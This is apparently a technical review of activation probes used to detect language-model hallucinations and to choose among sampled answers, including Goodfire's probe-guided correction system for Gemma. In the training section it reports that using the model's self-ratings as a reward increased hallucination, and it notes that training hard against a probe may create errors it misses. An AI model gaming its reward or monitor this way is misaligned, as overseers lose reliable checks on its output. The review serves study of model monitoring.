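| Detector | Llama: unassociated | Llama: associated | Mistral: unassociated | Mistral: associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

The probe detects missing knowledge well but confident false beliefs poorly. It still does better than answer probability on the associated errors, so the activations may contain some information about truth. But a small advantage could also come from how the groups are defined. Every associated error depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, while many correct answers fall below that average. A probe could partly separate the groups by this difference without any information about truth.

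Associated errors are also more common on popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. They made up 29% of Llama's errors on the most popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, and about 1% on the least popular. A benchmark full of obscure subjects will therefore probably overstate how well a monitor works in ordinary use. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse, it also did worse on associated errors, refusing only 33% of new questions that led to them, compared with 82% of those that led to unassociated errors.

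Common misconceptions pose a similar problem. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that earlier studies found in activations as consistency with most of the training examples. If most texts repeat a misconception, a probe that reads this signal will score it as true. The TruthfulQA result of Armstrong and colleagues is weak evidence against this. In three of their models, a direction fitted to 50 TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy on that benchmark by 38 to 45 points, while one fitted to science questions raised it by only 5 to 13. Fifty questions are too few to teach a probe which popular beliefs are false, so it more likely learned how the benchmark words its true and false options.

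What a probe measures may also depend on whether the model knows the subject. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds that when a model has the relevant knowledge, the truth signal depends mostly on information flowing from the question to the answer. When the model lacks that knowledge, the signal comes more from patterns in the answer itself. This second signal seems a lot like resemblance, and it matters for the obscure names and dates that monitors most often have to check.

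Fiction does not fit a true-or-false score. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for three values, true, false and neither. If a user asks for a story about an invented chemist, her date of birth is not an error, but it has no stored fact behind it and looks just like a hallucinated one. A monitor trained only on factual answers has no examples of such details labelled as acceptable, so it would probably flag many of them. The software would need another way to detect the request for fiction.

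### Trying to correct answers with the probe's direction

If a direction in the activations separates right answers from wrong ones, pushing the activations towards the "right" side might correct the model. Roy and colleagues tested this on seven models, using the same trivia questions on which output confidence had beaten the probes on their larger models. The table gives their detection results as AUROC. The last two columns give the probe's result just before the first answer token and four tokens later.

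| Model | Parameters | Best probe | Output confidence | Before the answer | Four tokens in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 | 0.633 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 | 0.551 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 | 0.647 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 | 0.592 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 | 0.604 |
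| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 | 0.601 |

Roy and colleagues see the probe's main advantage in its timing, because it can raise a flag before the model has written anything, when there is no output confidence to measure. They also report that the signal peaks at this point in larger models, but the evidence for a peak is weak. The drop over the next four tokens was significant in two models before correction for multiple tests, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.038. With seven tests, the correction they mention requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Neither result is significant after that correction, although the paper states that one is. The best probe scores are also higher than those before the answer, so they must come from a later token or a different layer.

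The effect of model size is just as unclear. The paper concludes that models below 400 million parameters have no usable signal, yet the best probe for GPT-2 Small did slightly better than the best probe for either of the two largest models. Results for the two smallest models are very noisy because those models answered only 10% to 13% of the 500 questions correctly, which leaves about 50 to 65 right answers to learn from.

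For the correction test, Roy and colleagues subtracted the average activations for one class of answer from those for the other to get a vector v. They added αv to the activations just before the first answer token, at the layer where the probe worked best, and let the model continue. They tried six values of α, from −3 to 3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and α.

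A result of exactly zero corrections is a little suspicious, because it stayed at zero even when tokens were sampled at random, which usually turns some wrong answers into right ones by itself. The pushes may have disrupted the answers, or the grading may have missed some corrections. The experiment also tested only a single push at one position. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* cites earlier work in which interventions along a truth direction nudged a model towards truthful completions.

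Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B's activations along a direction that separates refusals from confident wrong answers. Steering toward refusal made most wrong answers begin like a refusal, but only about a third of them ended as refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at the same rate. Steering the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the originally correct answers intact. The direction controlled whether the model tried to answer, but did not supply missing facts.

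### Why a readable signal need not be a lever

A probe finds a direction that predicts errors, but the model may not use that direction to choose its words. Adding αv to the activations h changes the probe's weighted sum from w·h + b to w·h + b + αw·v, which can move the score as far as one likes. The answer changes only if later layers respond to v in the right way, and fitting the probe does not ensure that they do.

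The direction also contains too little information to supply the right answer to each question. Steering adds the same vector whether that answer is 1934 or Hartford. The vector can produce a change that suits many questions, such as a refusal or a more cautious tone. It might also lead the model to give the right answer when that answer was already a close second, which could explain why steering has worked in some experiments and not in others.

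Sampling and selection avoid both problems. Random sampling produces the candidates, and the probe only has to rank a right one above the wrong ones. It does not have to contain the right answer or influence what the model writes. In the Volvo example, the model writes "Volvo" about once in 80 attempts, so 100 samples have about a 70% chance of including it. Majority vote would almost certainly return "BMW", while the probe would pick "Volvo" over all four wrong answers listed.

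## From flagging an answer to choosing one: what limits the gain

A score that is good at flagging wrong answers can still be poor at choosing among several answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which every answer to an easy question scores 0.95 and every answer to a hard one scores 0.05. Such a score could usefully flag answers to hard questions, but choosing among answers to one question would be random because they all have the same score.

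From here on, a high score means "probably correct". For a probe that estimates falsehood, that is 1 minus its score.

### Ranking answers to the same question

Within-problem AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong answer to the same question, with ties counting as half. Only questions with both right and wrong samples contribute. The usual AUROC pools the answers to all questions, so most of its comparisons are between answers to different questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

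pooled AUROC = λ × (within-problem AUROC) + (1 − λ) × (between-problem AUROC)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. It is usually tiny. With 100 questions and 10 samples each, five right and five wrong, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs, of which 2,500 compare answers to the same question, so λ is 1%. If the ranking within questions went from perfect to random, the pooled AUROC would fall by only 0.005.

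The table compares the two measures for four kinds of score.

| Score | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of an agent's task, ignoring the attempt itself | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Probe on the first four tokens of a mathematics solution | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| Model's certainty about each token of its reasoning | 0.799 | 0.583 |
| Language model reviewing finished software fixes | 0.79 | 0.75 |

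The difficulty figures come from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which also tested predictors that do read the attempt. Within a task, these did hardly better, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54. The certainty figures are from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), where 99% of the pairs of right and wrong answers came from different questions.

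Bulut obtained the probe figures by rebuilding a published experiment on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The within-problem figure covers 22 mathematics problems with 256 solutions each. After four tokens, the model has written almost none of its solution, so the probe can detect little besides the problem itself. Even a probe that Bulut trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached only 0.556 after 32 tokens.

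Probes do better once the model has finished reasoning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a linear probe to activations from just before the final answer, using 10,000 trivia questions and two reasoning models. The probe was very well calibrated. On new trivia questions, its score differed from Qwen3-14B's actual accuracy by 0.015 on average, compared with 0.178 for the confidence the model stated in words. But the probe's within-problem AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for the other model, 0.07 to 0.24 below the pooled figure, depending on the dataset. Counting how many samples agreed with an answer ranked the answers just as well, and the probe's choices were about as accurate as majority vote. Xi and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe to measure confidence but not to choose between answers.

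A higher within-problem AUROC is possible, but the reason needs checking. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 same-question pairs, while token probabilities and features of the question did so in 52%. In a second set of 237 pairs, the probe ranked 76% correctly when the wrong attempt committed to an answer sooner, but only 52% of the rest, which is close to chance. The probe may mostly detect how close the model is to settling on an answer, which would not help to choose between two attempts that settle at the same time.

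The software reviewer comes from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, in which Srinivasan Iyengar analyses how verifier errors limit repeated sampling. The reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed fix and estimates whether it works. Its average score for a task correlated with how often the agent solved that task (r = 0.59), so some of its pooled AUROC of 0.79 comes from separating easy tasks from hard ones. Within a task, the AUROC was still 0.75, perhaps because the reviewer can check a finished fix for specific mistakes.

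Within-problem AUROC determines exactly how much a second sample helps. Suppose each sample is right with probability p. Two samples are both right with probability p², and exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p). In the second case, the selector picks the right one with probability A, the AUROC for that question. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, therefore obtain

accuracy with two samples = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

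With p = 0.3, a single sample is right 30% of the time. Using the probe to choose between two samples raises that to 36% if its AUROC, A, is 0.65 and to 41% if A is 0.75. A perfect selector would reach 51%. With more than two samples, A alone no longer determines the accuracy, because two probes with the same AUROC can make very different errors.

### Accepting or rejecting each answer

The simplest selector to analyse uses a threshold. It accepts every candidate that scores above the threshold and returns one of them at random. If it accepts none, it returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Its success on a question depends on the number of samples N and three probabilities:

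- p, the chance that a sample is right
- t, the chance that the selector accepts a right answer (the true-accept rate)
- f, the chance that it accepts a wrong one (the false-accept rate)

A sample is both right and accepted with probability a = tp. It is accepted, whether right or wrong, with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The selector rejects all N samples with probability (1 − s)^N, so it has something to return with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whatever it returns is right with probability a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. Multiplying the two gives Iyengar's formula:

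success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s, the precision ceiling, because more samples raise the chance that the selector accepts an answer but not the chance that an accepted answer is right.

If p = 0.3, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, then a = 0.24, s = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38, and the ceiling is 0.24/0.38, or 63%. The table compares this selector with three others and with coverage.

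| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 76% | 99.7% | 100% |
| t = 0.8, f = 0.2 | 24% | 54% | 63% | 63% |
| t = 1, f = 0.2 | 30% | 61% | 68% | 68% |
| t = 0.8, f = 0.05 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 87% |
| t = 0.4, f = 0.02 | 12% | 39% | 81% | 90% |

With 16 samples, a right answer is almost always available, yet the first selector fails more than a third of the time. Accepting every right answer would raise its ceiling by only five points, while cutting false acceptances from 20% to 5% would raise it to 87%. The reason is easier to see in odds. The odds that an accepted answer is right are

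a/(s − a) = (p/(1 − p)) × (t/f)

Raising t from 0.8 to 1 multiplies these odds by 1.25, and cutting f to a quarter of its value multiplies them by four. A second check lowers f if it catches some of the remaining wrong answers. *T1* (2025) uses this reasoning to justify adding a tool-based check to a small model's verifier.

Raising a probe's threshold lowers both t and f. The last row could be the first selector's probe at a much higher threshold. The higher threshold gives worse results with four samples, because the probe often rejects all of them, but far better results with 16. The best threshold therefore depends on how many samples the developer draws.

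With one sample, filtering can only reduce the number of right answers returned. Iyengar found that when an agent had a single attempt, a threshold of 0.5 on the software reviewer's score lowered the share of issues the agent resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The best policy was to ignore the reviewer when the agent had one attempt, use a lenient threshold with two attempts, and use a stricter one with four or more.

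The system can also keep sampling until an answer passes, instead of fixing N in advance. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show that this takes 1/s samples on average. That is 2.6 for the first selector in the table and 7.5 for the strict one. Success is then exactly a/s, and their result amounts to

a/s − p = p(1 − p)(t − f)/s

The gain over a single unfiltered sample is zero when the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It also shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, where there are few right answers to find or few wrong ones to remove.

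### Returning the top-scoring answer

Best-of-N needs no threshold. Let H(y) be the chance that a random sample, right or wrong, scores below y. When ties are impossible, Iyengar's formula is

success = N × p × (average of H(y)^(N − 1) over the scores y of right answers)

Any of the N candidates could win, and each is correct with probability p. A correct candidate with score y wins only if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability H(y)^(N − 1).

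Because of that exponent, only the top of the score range matters when N is large. With 100 samples, a candidate that scores higher than 90% of the answers the model could generate has a 0.003% chance of beating the other 99, while one that scores higher than 99% has a 37% chance. The chosen answer nearly always comes from the extreme top, so the chance that it is right approaches the share of right answers in that range, however well the probe ranks everything below.

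In a hypothetical example, we again ask the model when Ada Merrow, the invented chemist, left her laboratory. The samples fall into three score bands, and best-of-N breaks ties at random.

| Score band | Right samples | Wrong samples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 55% |
| High | 25% | 13% |
| Very high | 0% | 2% |

The 2% might all give the year when a better-known colleague left, a mistake that this probe scores as almost certainly true. The probe's within-problem AUROC is still 0.80. Best-of-N improves from 30% with one sample to 56% with six, then falls to 48% with 16 and 18% with 64. With 64 samples, there is a 73% chance that at least one contains the mistake, and best-of-N selects it whenever it appears. Picking at random among the samples in the top two bands would succeed 62.5% of the time with 64 samples, because a sample with the mistake would be no more likely to be picked than any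 one right answer.

Dorner and colleagues describe these effects with the ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate t against the false-accept rate f as the threshold moves. A very strict threshold is near the origin, where both rates are 0. If the curve starts there with slope m, then best-of-N and threshold selection both approach

limit = mp/(mp + 1 − p)

The slope m measures how much more often right answers reach the very top scores than wrong answers do. With p = 0.3, a slope of 4 gives a limit of 63% and a slope of 20 gives 90%. In the Merrow example the slope is 0, so best-of-N eventually fails every time. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N never gets worse with more samples if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as f grows. It can get worse only when some higher scores are less reliable than lower ones, as in the Merrow example. (Training or selecting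 hard against a probe may create such errors, which is a separate problem.)

We can't predict that limit well from the first few samples, because the gain from a second sample depends on the area under the whole curve, while the limit depends only on the curve's slope at one corner. Without further assumptions, results for small N are compatible with an eventual success rate of either 0% or 100%.

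Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen and Llama models as both answerers and judges. For each of a few school mathematics questions, they collected 1,000 answers, had judge models score them, and measured the ROC curves. The accuracy they calculated from these curves closely matched what they observed. On one question, the judges' best-of-N accuracies were almost the same up to three samples, then diverged. The verifiers were judge models, but the mathematics applies to any score, including a probe's.

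They also compared best-of-N with sampling until an answer passes a threshold. For the same average number of samples, the threshold method was more accurate when that number was small, but the difference disappeared as it grew. Best-of-N has the practical advantage that the developer knows the number of samples in advance and can draw them all at once.

Whether picking the top-scoring answer works better than accepting or rejecting answers also depends on the verifier. On software issues, Iyengar found that taking the reviewer's top-scoring fix beat every fixed threshold tested when there were two or more candidates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer scored highest by a system that combines many weak verifiers was right about 43% of the time, while accepting or rejecting with a single call to a judge model reached 46% to 49%. On mathematics, the same combined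 score easily beat the judges.

The top of the score range is also hard to measure, because few samples reach it. For the software reviewer, Iyengar's forecast for 16 samples was 2.4 points too high when it used the measured distribution of scores within a task. Replacing the ends of that distribution with those of a bell curve made the forecast 7.4 points too low. To use a probe with large N, a developer would need many labelled samples with the highest scores, and the AUROC from a modest test set doesn't adequately replace them.

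### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

So far, a wrong answer has counted as just as bad as no answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, penalized wrong answers more heavily. They had models write short Python programs, resampling until one passed the benchmark's unit tests, and then used more thorough tests to find incorrect programs that had passed. A correct program earned 1 point, an incorrect one lost a fixed number of points, and giving up earned 0.

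When the penalty for a wrong program was four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though compute was not penalized. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to try at all.

Each further attempt is riskier because the system makes it only after the selector rejects the earlier ones, which happens mostly on hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and each attempt succeeds 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are right. If the first attempt fails the tests, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%. Only 58% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are right,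 and 42% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does four times as much harm, one attempt is best, and above about five times, none is worthwhile.

The precision ceiling also limits how far sampling can make up for a weak model. If a stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the weak model's ceiling, the weak model can't match it with any number of samples. Stroebl and colleagues found this for many models they compared with GPT-4o.

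A stronger model's wrong answers can be harder to catch. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs were still more reliable, because far fewer of its programs were wrong. Adjusting the acceptance threshold, for verifiers that have one, may fix much of this problem. At one fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong mathematics answers more often from a 70B Llama model than from an 8B one. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. A probe's threshold probably needs resetting in the same way whenever the model that writes the answers changes.

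### When errors are shared

The success formula assumes that samples for a given question are independent. Each is right with the same probability p, and the selector's verdict on one has no effect on its verdict on another. The formula therefore applies to one question at a time, and success on a benchmark is the average over its questions. Putting average values into the formula instead can give a very different result.

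Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, solved 27% of mathematics problems per attempt on average. If every problem were equally hard, its coverage with ten attempts would be 96%. Iyengar measured 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The false-accept rate also varies between questions. Suppose a probe accepts every wrong answer on a fifth of questions and none on the others. Its average f is 0.2, as in the first selector above. If p = 0.3 and t = 0.8 on every question, the ceiling is 100% on four fifths of the questions and 26% on the rest, which averages 85%. A probe whose errors are spread evenly has a ceiling of only 63%. But the first probe's remaining failures are nearly all on the same questions, and drawing more samples will not remove them.

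The questions on which the probe does badly may also be the ones the model rarely gets right, such as those where it confidently holds a false belief. Xi and colleagues tested such cases by asking multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer in every order, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. If the right answer appears in only 5% of samples and the probe accepts every wrong answer, the ceiling is about 4%.

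Repeating the verification doesn't necessarily help. Running the same probe again on the same text gives the same score. Different judge models can disagree, but they share many errors. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict of nine such calls increased the acceptance rate of right answers (t) from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers (f) from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra calls raise the precision ceiling only if t grows by a larger factor than f, and here f grew by a slightly larger factor. The average ceiling across problems stayed at about 72%.

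On GPQA, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%. With 64 samples, success rose by 4.8 points, compared with the 10 points predicted by applying the judges' average error rates to every question. Combining several probes could help in the same way, but probes trained on the same labels would probably make many of the same errors.

Adding samples from a second model is another way to get different mistakes, but models tend to fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each solved 38 of the 128 mathematics problems less than 5% of the time, and their success rates across problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two would have added about 5 points if their failures were independent, but Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6.

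## Choosing among sampled corrections: the Goodfire experiment

Best-of-N on whole answers helps little when each answer contains dozens of claims. If an answer has about 64 claims and more than a quarter of them are false, no number of samples is likely to include one with no errors. A system can instead keep a single answer and sample several corrections for each claim that a probe flags. Prasad and colleagues built such a system at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Choosing among samples contributes only a small part of that reduction, but the results table shows that extra samples have a much larger effect with the model before training.

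### Four probes

Two of the probes monitor the answer as the model writes it, and two grade interventions, the passages that the model writes to repair a flagged claim. Layer numbers start at the bottom of the model.

| Probe | What it estimates | Layers it reads | AUROC in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 20 | 0.88 |
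| Classification | Whether a claim is false | 20 and 30 | 0.94 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the false claim | 20 | 0.88 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the part that is false | 20 and 30 | 0.88 |

The localization probe is a small transformer with four layers. The others are attention probes with 8 to 32 heads, so each can weight the tokens in several ways.

All the labels come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model. It extracted about five million claims from 76,849 of Gemma's answers and checked them by searching the web. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. Unlike Obeso and colleagues, Prasad and colleagues count only the unsupported claims as hallucinations.

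To get training data for the two grading probes, they showed Gemma 1.14 million of its own unsupported claims. The prompt describes each one as part of a student's answer that a grader has flagged as possibly false. Gemma then has to choose one of three actions and write a short passage to match:

- maintain the claim, if it is certain that the claim is true
- correct it, if it knows the right fact
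- retract it, if it does not know

Gemma corrected 48% of the claims, maintained 40% and retracted 13%. Gemini then graded the corrections and retractions, again using web search. A correction counts as "fixed" only if it removes the error completely and adds no new one. Of the corrections, 15% met this standard and 73% failed to address the error. Of the retractions, 69% withdrew the right thing, a higher success rate because a retraction only requires identifying what is wrong. By these figures, a single intervention by the untrained model should repair about one false claim in six.

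The correction probe learned to predict which of five grades Gemini would give, and the retraction probe learned to predict which of three. The score used for selection is the probability the probe assigns to the best grade. In examples from Prasad and colleagues, a successful correction scored 0.94 and a failed one 0.003, but another failed correction scored 0.79, and best-of-N is vulnerable to this kind of error.

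### The monitor in use

The system flags a claim when the classification probe's score reaches 0.7. The monitor's 85% precision and 56% recall given earlier are for the trained model with corrections inserted into the text. When corrections were kept out of the text, precision was 88% and recall was 61%.

The threshold of 0.7 is fairly strict, and the validation test that gave the probe its AUROC of 0.94 was easier, so these results may look poor by comparison. In validation, the classification probe scored claims that Gemini had marked out, using activations from the original model. In use, it depends on the localization probe to find each claim, and it reads the activations of a model that has since been trained further.

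Prasad and colleagues matched flags to errors in a way that slightly favors precision. When one of the monitor's flags did not overlap with any error on Gemini's list, Gemini checked the flagged claim separately, and the flag counted as correct if Gemini found the claim unsupported. The researchers did not add these errors to the list used to compute recall.

### From a flag to a correction

The procedure for each prompt is:

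1. The model writes an answer of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. The localization probe marks out the claims, and the classification probe scores them.
3. The software takes the first claim that scores at least 0.7. If there is none, it returns the answer.
4. In a separate prompt, the model writes N candidate interventions for that claim. Each is at most 384 tokens long and names its action.
5. The software picks an action by majority vote among the candidates.
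6. Among the candidates with the winning action, it picks the one that the matching probe scores highest.
7. It either inserts the chosen passage after the false claim, and the model writes the rest of the answer again from there, or it stores the passage separately and leaves the answer unchanged.
8. It repeats the process from step 2 on the text that follows, until it finds no more flags, has made 30 interventions or reaches the length limit.

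Best-of-N therefore chooses between interventions on one claim rather than between whole answers. The vote in step 5 is necessary because the two grading probes' scores are not comparable. Retractions succeed far more often than corrections, so picking the highest score overall would probably favour retractions even when the model knew the right fact.

The original error stays in the text, followed by its correction. In one example, the model writes that Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times, then corrects the number to seven, all as a player. The inserted corrections usually begin with a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", so the answer reads as though its writer had noticed the mistake.

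### What more samples add before training

Prasad and colleagues drew 256 interventions from the untrained model for each flagged claim and applied the selection procedure to subsets of different sizes. They stored the interventions separately, so the answers did not change. The figures below are the share of caught errors that Gemini judged to be fixed or properly retracted. They are calculated from the paper's results table and averaged over its three random seeds.

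| Candidates (N) | Fixed | Retracted | Total, probe chooses | Total, model grades itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 16.2% | 23.6% | 20.3% |
| 16 | 10.2% | 18.6% | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| 64 | 12.4% | 19.9% | 32.3% | 21.9% |
| 256 | 14.0% | 20.4% | 34.5% | 21.8% |

Using the probes to choose among 256 candidates repairs twice as many errors as generating only one. The gain from each fourfold increase in the number of candidates shrinks steadily, from 6.5 points to 2.2. Retractions barely improve beyond 64 candidates, but corrections are still improving at 256. The total never falls, so if the probes give very high scores to some bad corrections, these aren't chosen often enough at 256 candidates to outweigh the gains.

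The total may stay at about a third because the probes miss good candidates or because the model rarely writes any. Measuring coverage would show which, but Gemini would have to grade all 256 candidates for every claim, and the probes are supposed to avoid that grading.

Some of the gain comes from the vote. A single intervention often maintains the false claim, and this happens less as N grows. The table doesn't include random picks among the candidates with the winning action, so the vote's contribution can't be measured directly. However, the self-graded results use the same candidates and the same vote, so the difference between the last two columns comes entirely from how the candidates are ranked.

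### The model as its own grader

For the self-graded results, Gemma rated each intervention from 0 to 10 using a written rubric with five worked examples. With 256 candidates, choosing by these ratings repaired 21.8% of caught errors, 12.6 percentage points less than choosing by probe. (The paper's text gives the difference as "nearly 15" points, which does not match its table.) The contrast is sharpest for corrections, where the share of errors fixed stays just under 6% from eight candidates onwards with self-grading but keeps rising, to 14%, with the probe.

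The probe's AUROC of 0.88 pools interventions on different claims, so it provides little evidence of how well the probe ranks interventions on the same claim. But the probe chooses much better than self-grading from identical sets of candidates, so it must be able to rank interventions within a claim to some extent.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of the interventions, and that Gemma cannot express this ranking in words. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven. The two grading probes learned from more than 600,000 interventions graded by Gemini, which also graded the final test, while Gemma had only the rubric and its examples. A text-based grader trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. Obeso and colleagues provide some support for the conclusion, since they found on a different task that training models to report their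 own errors in long answers helped only a little.

The rating scale may also limit self-grading. There are only 11 possible ratings, so many of the 256 candidates probably tie for the top one, and the choice among them is arbitrary. A probe's score can separate candidates that are nearly equal.

In an earlier version of the project, Goodfire also used Gemma's ratings of itself as the reward in training, and the model hallucinated more than before. Goodfire attributes this to how poorly the ratings separated good interventions from bad ones, but did not repeat the experiment with the final system because of its cost.

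### The cost to true claims

Some of the flagged claims are true, and the right response to those is to maintain them. The untrained model did so 37% of the time with one candidate, but the share fell quickly as N grew. Prasad and colleagues take this into account with a measure they call direct reduction. For the untrained model, it is

direct reduction = (C × r − FP × (1 − S)) / G

- C is the number of false claims the monitor catches per answer (10.9 on average)
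- r is the share of those that the intervention repairs
- FP is the number of true claims it flags per answer (1.2)
- S is the share of those that the intervention maintains
- G is the number of false claims per answer (17.5)

With one candidate, the system repairs 10.9 × 0.171 = 1.86 false claims per answer and wrongly corrects or retracts 1.2 × 0.63 = 0.75 true ones. The net gain is 1.11 claims, or 6% of the false claims in the answer. The next table gives the same calculation for larger N.

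| Candidates (N) | Flagged true claims left alone | False claims repaired per answer | True claims spoiled per answer | Net gain, as a share of all false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1.86 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 4 | 15% | 2.57 | 1.02 | 9% |
| 16 | 5% | 3.14 | 1.14 | 11% |
| 64 | 1.4% | 3.52 | 1.18 | 13% |
| 256 | 0.5% | 3.75 | 1.19 | 15% |

When we count the errors that the monitor misses and the true claims that the system damages, the improvement from 17.1% to 34.5% becomes one from 6% to 15%. For self-grading, the same calculation gives a net gain of 6% with one candidate and 7% with 256, because extra damage to true claims cancels nearly everything it gains from more samples.

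The damage grows because of how the vote works. The paper's appendix describes a vote among maintaining, correcting and retracting a claim, but the main text mentions only correction and retraction, and the results fit the main text better. In a three-way vote, a claim that most candidates maintained would be left alone at any N. In the experiment, the share of claims left alone falls towards zero as N grows, as it would if the system left a claim alone only when every candidate maintained it.

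Counting the votes to maintain might not help much, however. Gemma maintained 37% of the true claims in this test and 40% of the false claims in the training data. The two sets are not strictly comparable, but whether Gemma maintains a claim seems to have little to do with whether the claim is true. In that case, raising the monitor's threshold would protect true claims better, though it would also let more errors through.

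Direct reduction is a rough measure because it gives every repair and every spoiled claim equal weight. A retraction marks a claim as doubtful without giving the right fact, yet it counts as much as a full correction. Likewise, needlessly casting doubt on a true claim counts as much as replacing it with a false one.

Drawing 256 candidates per claim also takes a lot of computation. The monitor flags about 12 claims per answer, so the model writes about 3,100 interventions. At 180 tokens each, the average length during training, it generates roughly 560,000 tokens to repair an answer of at most 4,096 tokens. Sixteen candidates per claim need about 35,000 tokens and provide well over half of the extra net gain. Scoring the candidates with the probes takes little computation by comparison. Having Gemini check 3,100 interventions would cost more than $100 per answer at the price Prasad and colleagues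 quote, $35 per thousand searches.

### Training the model to write better interventions

The grading probes were also used as a reward. Over 360 training steps, Gemma wrote 32 interventions for each of many flagged claims, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely. During this training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Copies of the original Gemma also checked that each intervention was readable, specific and carried out the action it named. Interventions that maintained the claim received no reward.

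Retracting is easier than correcting, so a retraction could earn a reward of at most 0.65, while a correction could earn up to 0.95. A further penalty on retractions rose or fell during training to keep the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions. In the results table, the model at step 60 was retracting 50% of the errors caught and correcting only 3%. The adjustment then took effect, and by step 96 corrections had risen to 10%, though the combined total had dropped from 53% to 31%. By the end of training, the total was back to 52%, with corrections at 17%.

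So a model can reach the final repair rate by retracting almost everything. This may be good enough for some purposes, since a warning about an invented citation is useful even without the real one. But a fixed sentence that named the flagged claim and advised the reader to check it would also give a warning, with no training or extra samples. Prasad and colleagues do not report a comparison with this baseline.

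The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning, in which Gemma learned directly from the data used for the correction and retraction probes. With interventions inserted into the answers and one candidate per claim, the fine-tuned model had 39% fewer hallucinations than the original, while the model trained by reinforcement learning had 57% fewer. They tested the fine-tuned model with only one seed.

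Probes made the reinforcement learning affordable. The first 300 steps required grading nearly ten million interventions. Prasad and colleagues estimate that web searches alone would have cost $344,000 with Gemini as the grader, compared with about $3,800 of computing for their own reward system.

### What makes up the 58%

The headline result comes from 999 test prompts about biographies, medicine, law and academic citations. It combines three effects:

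- The trained model makes fewer errors even without a monitor, which accounts for 10 points.
- Interventions inserted into the answer reduce the number of errors in the text that follows, which accounts for 35.
- The interventions repair flagged errors, which accounts for 13 after subtracting the true claims they spoil.

The table compares this system with simpler versions. The percentages, again calculated from the results table, are all shares of the original model's hallucinations. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

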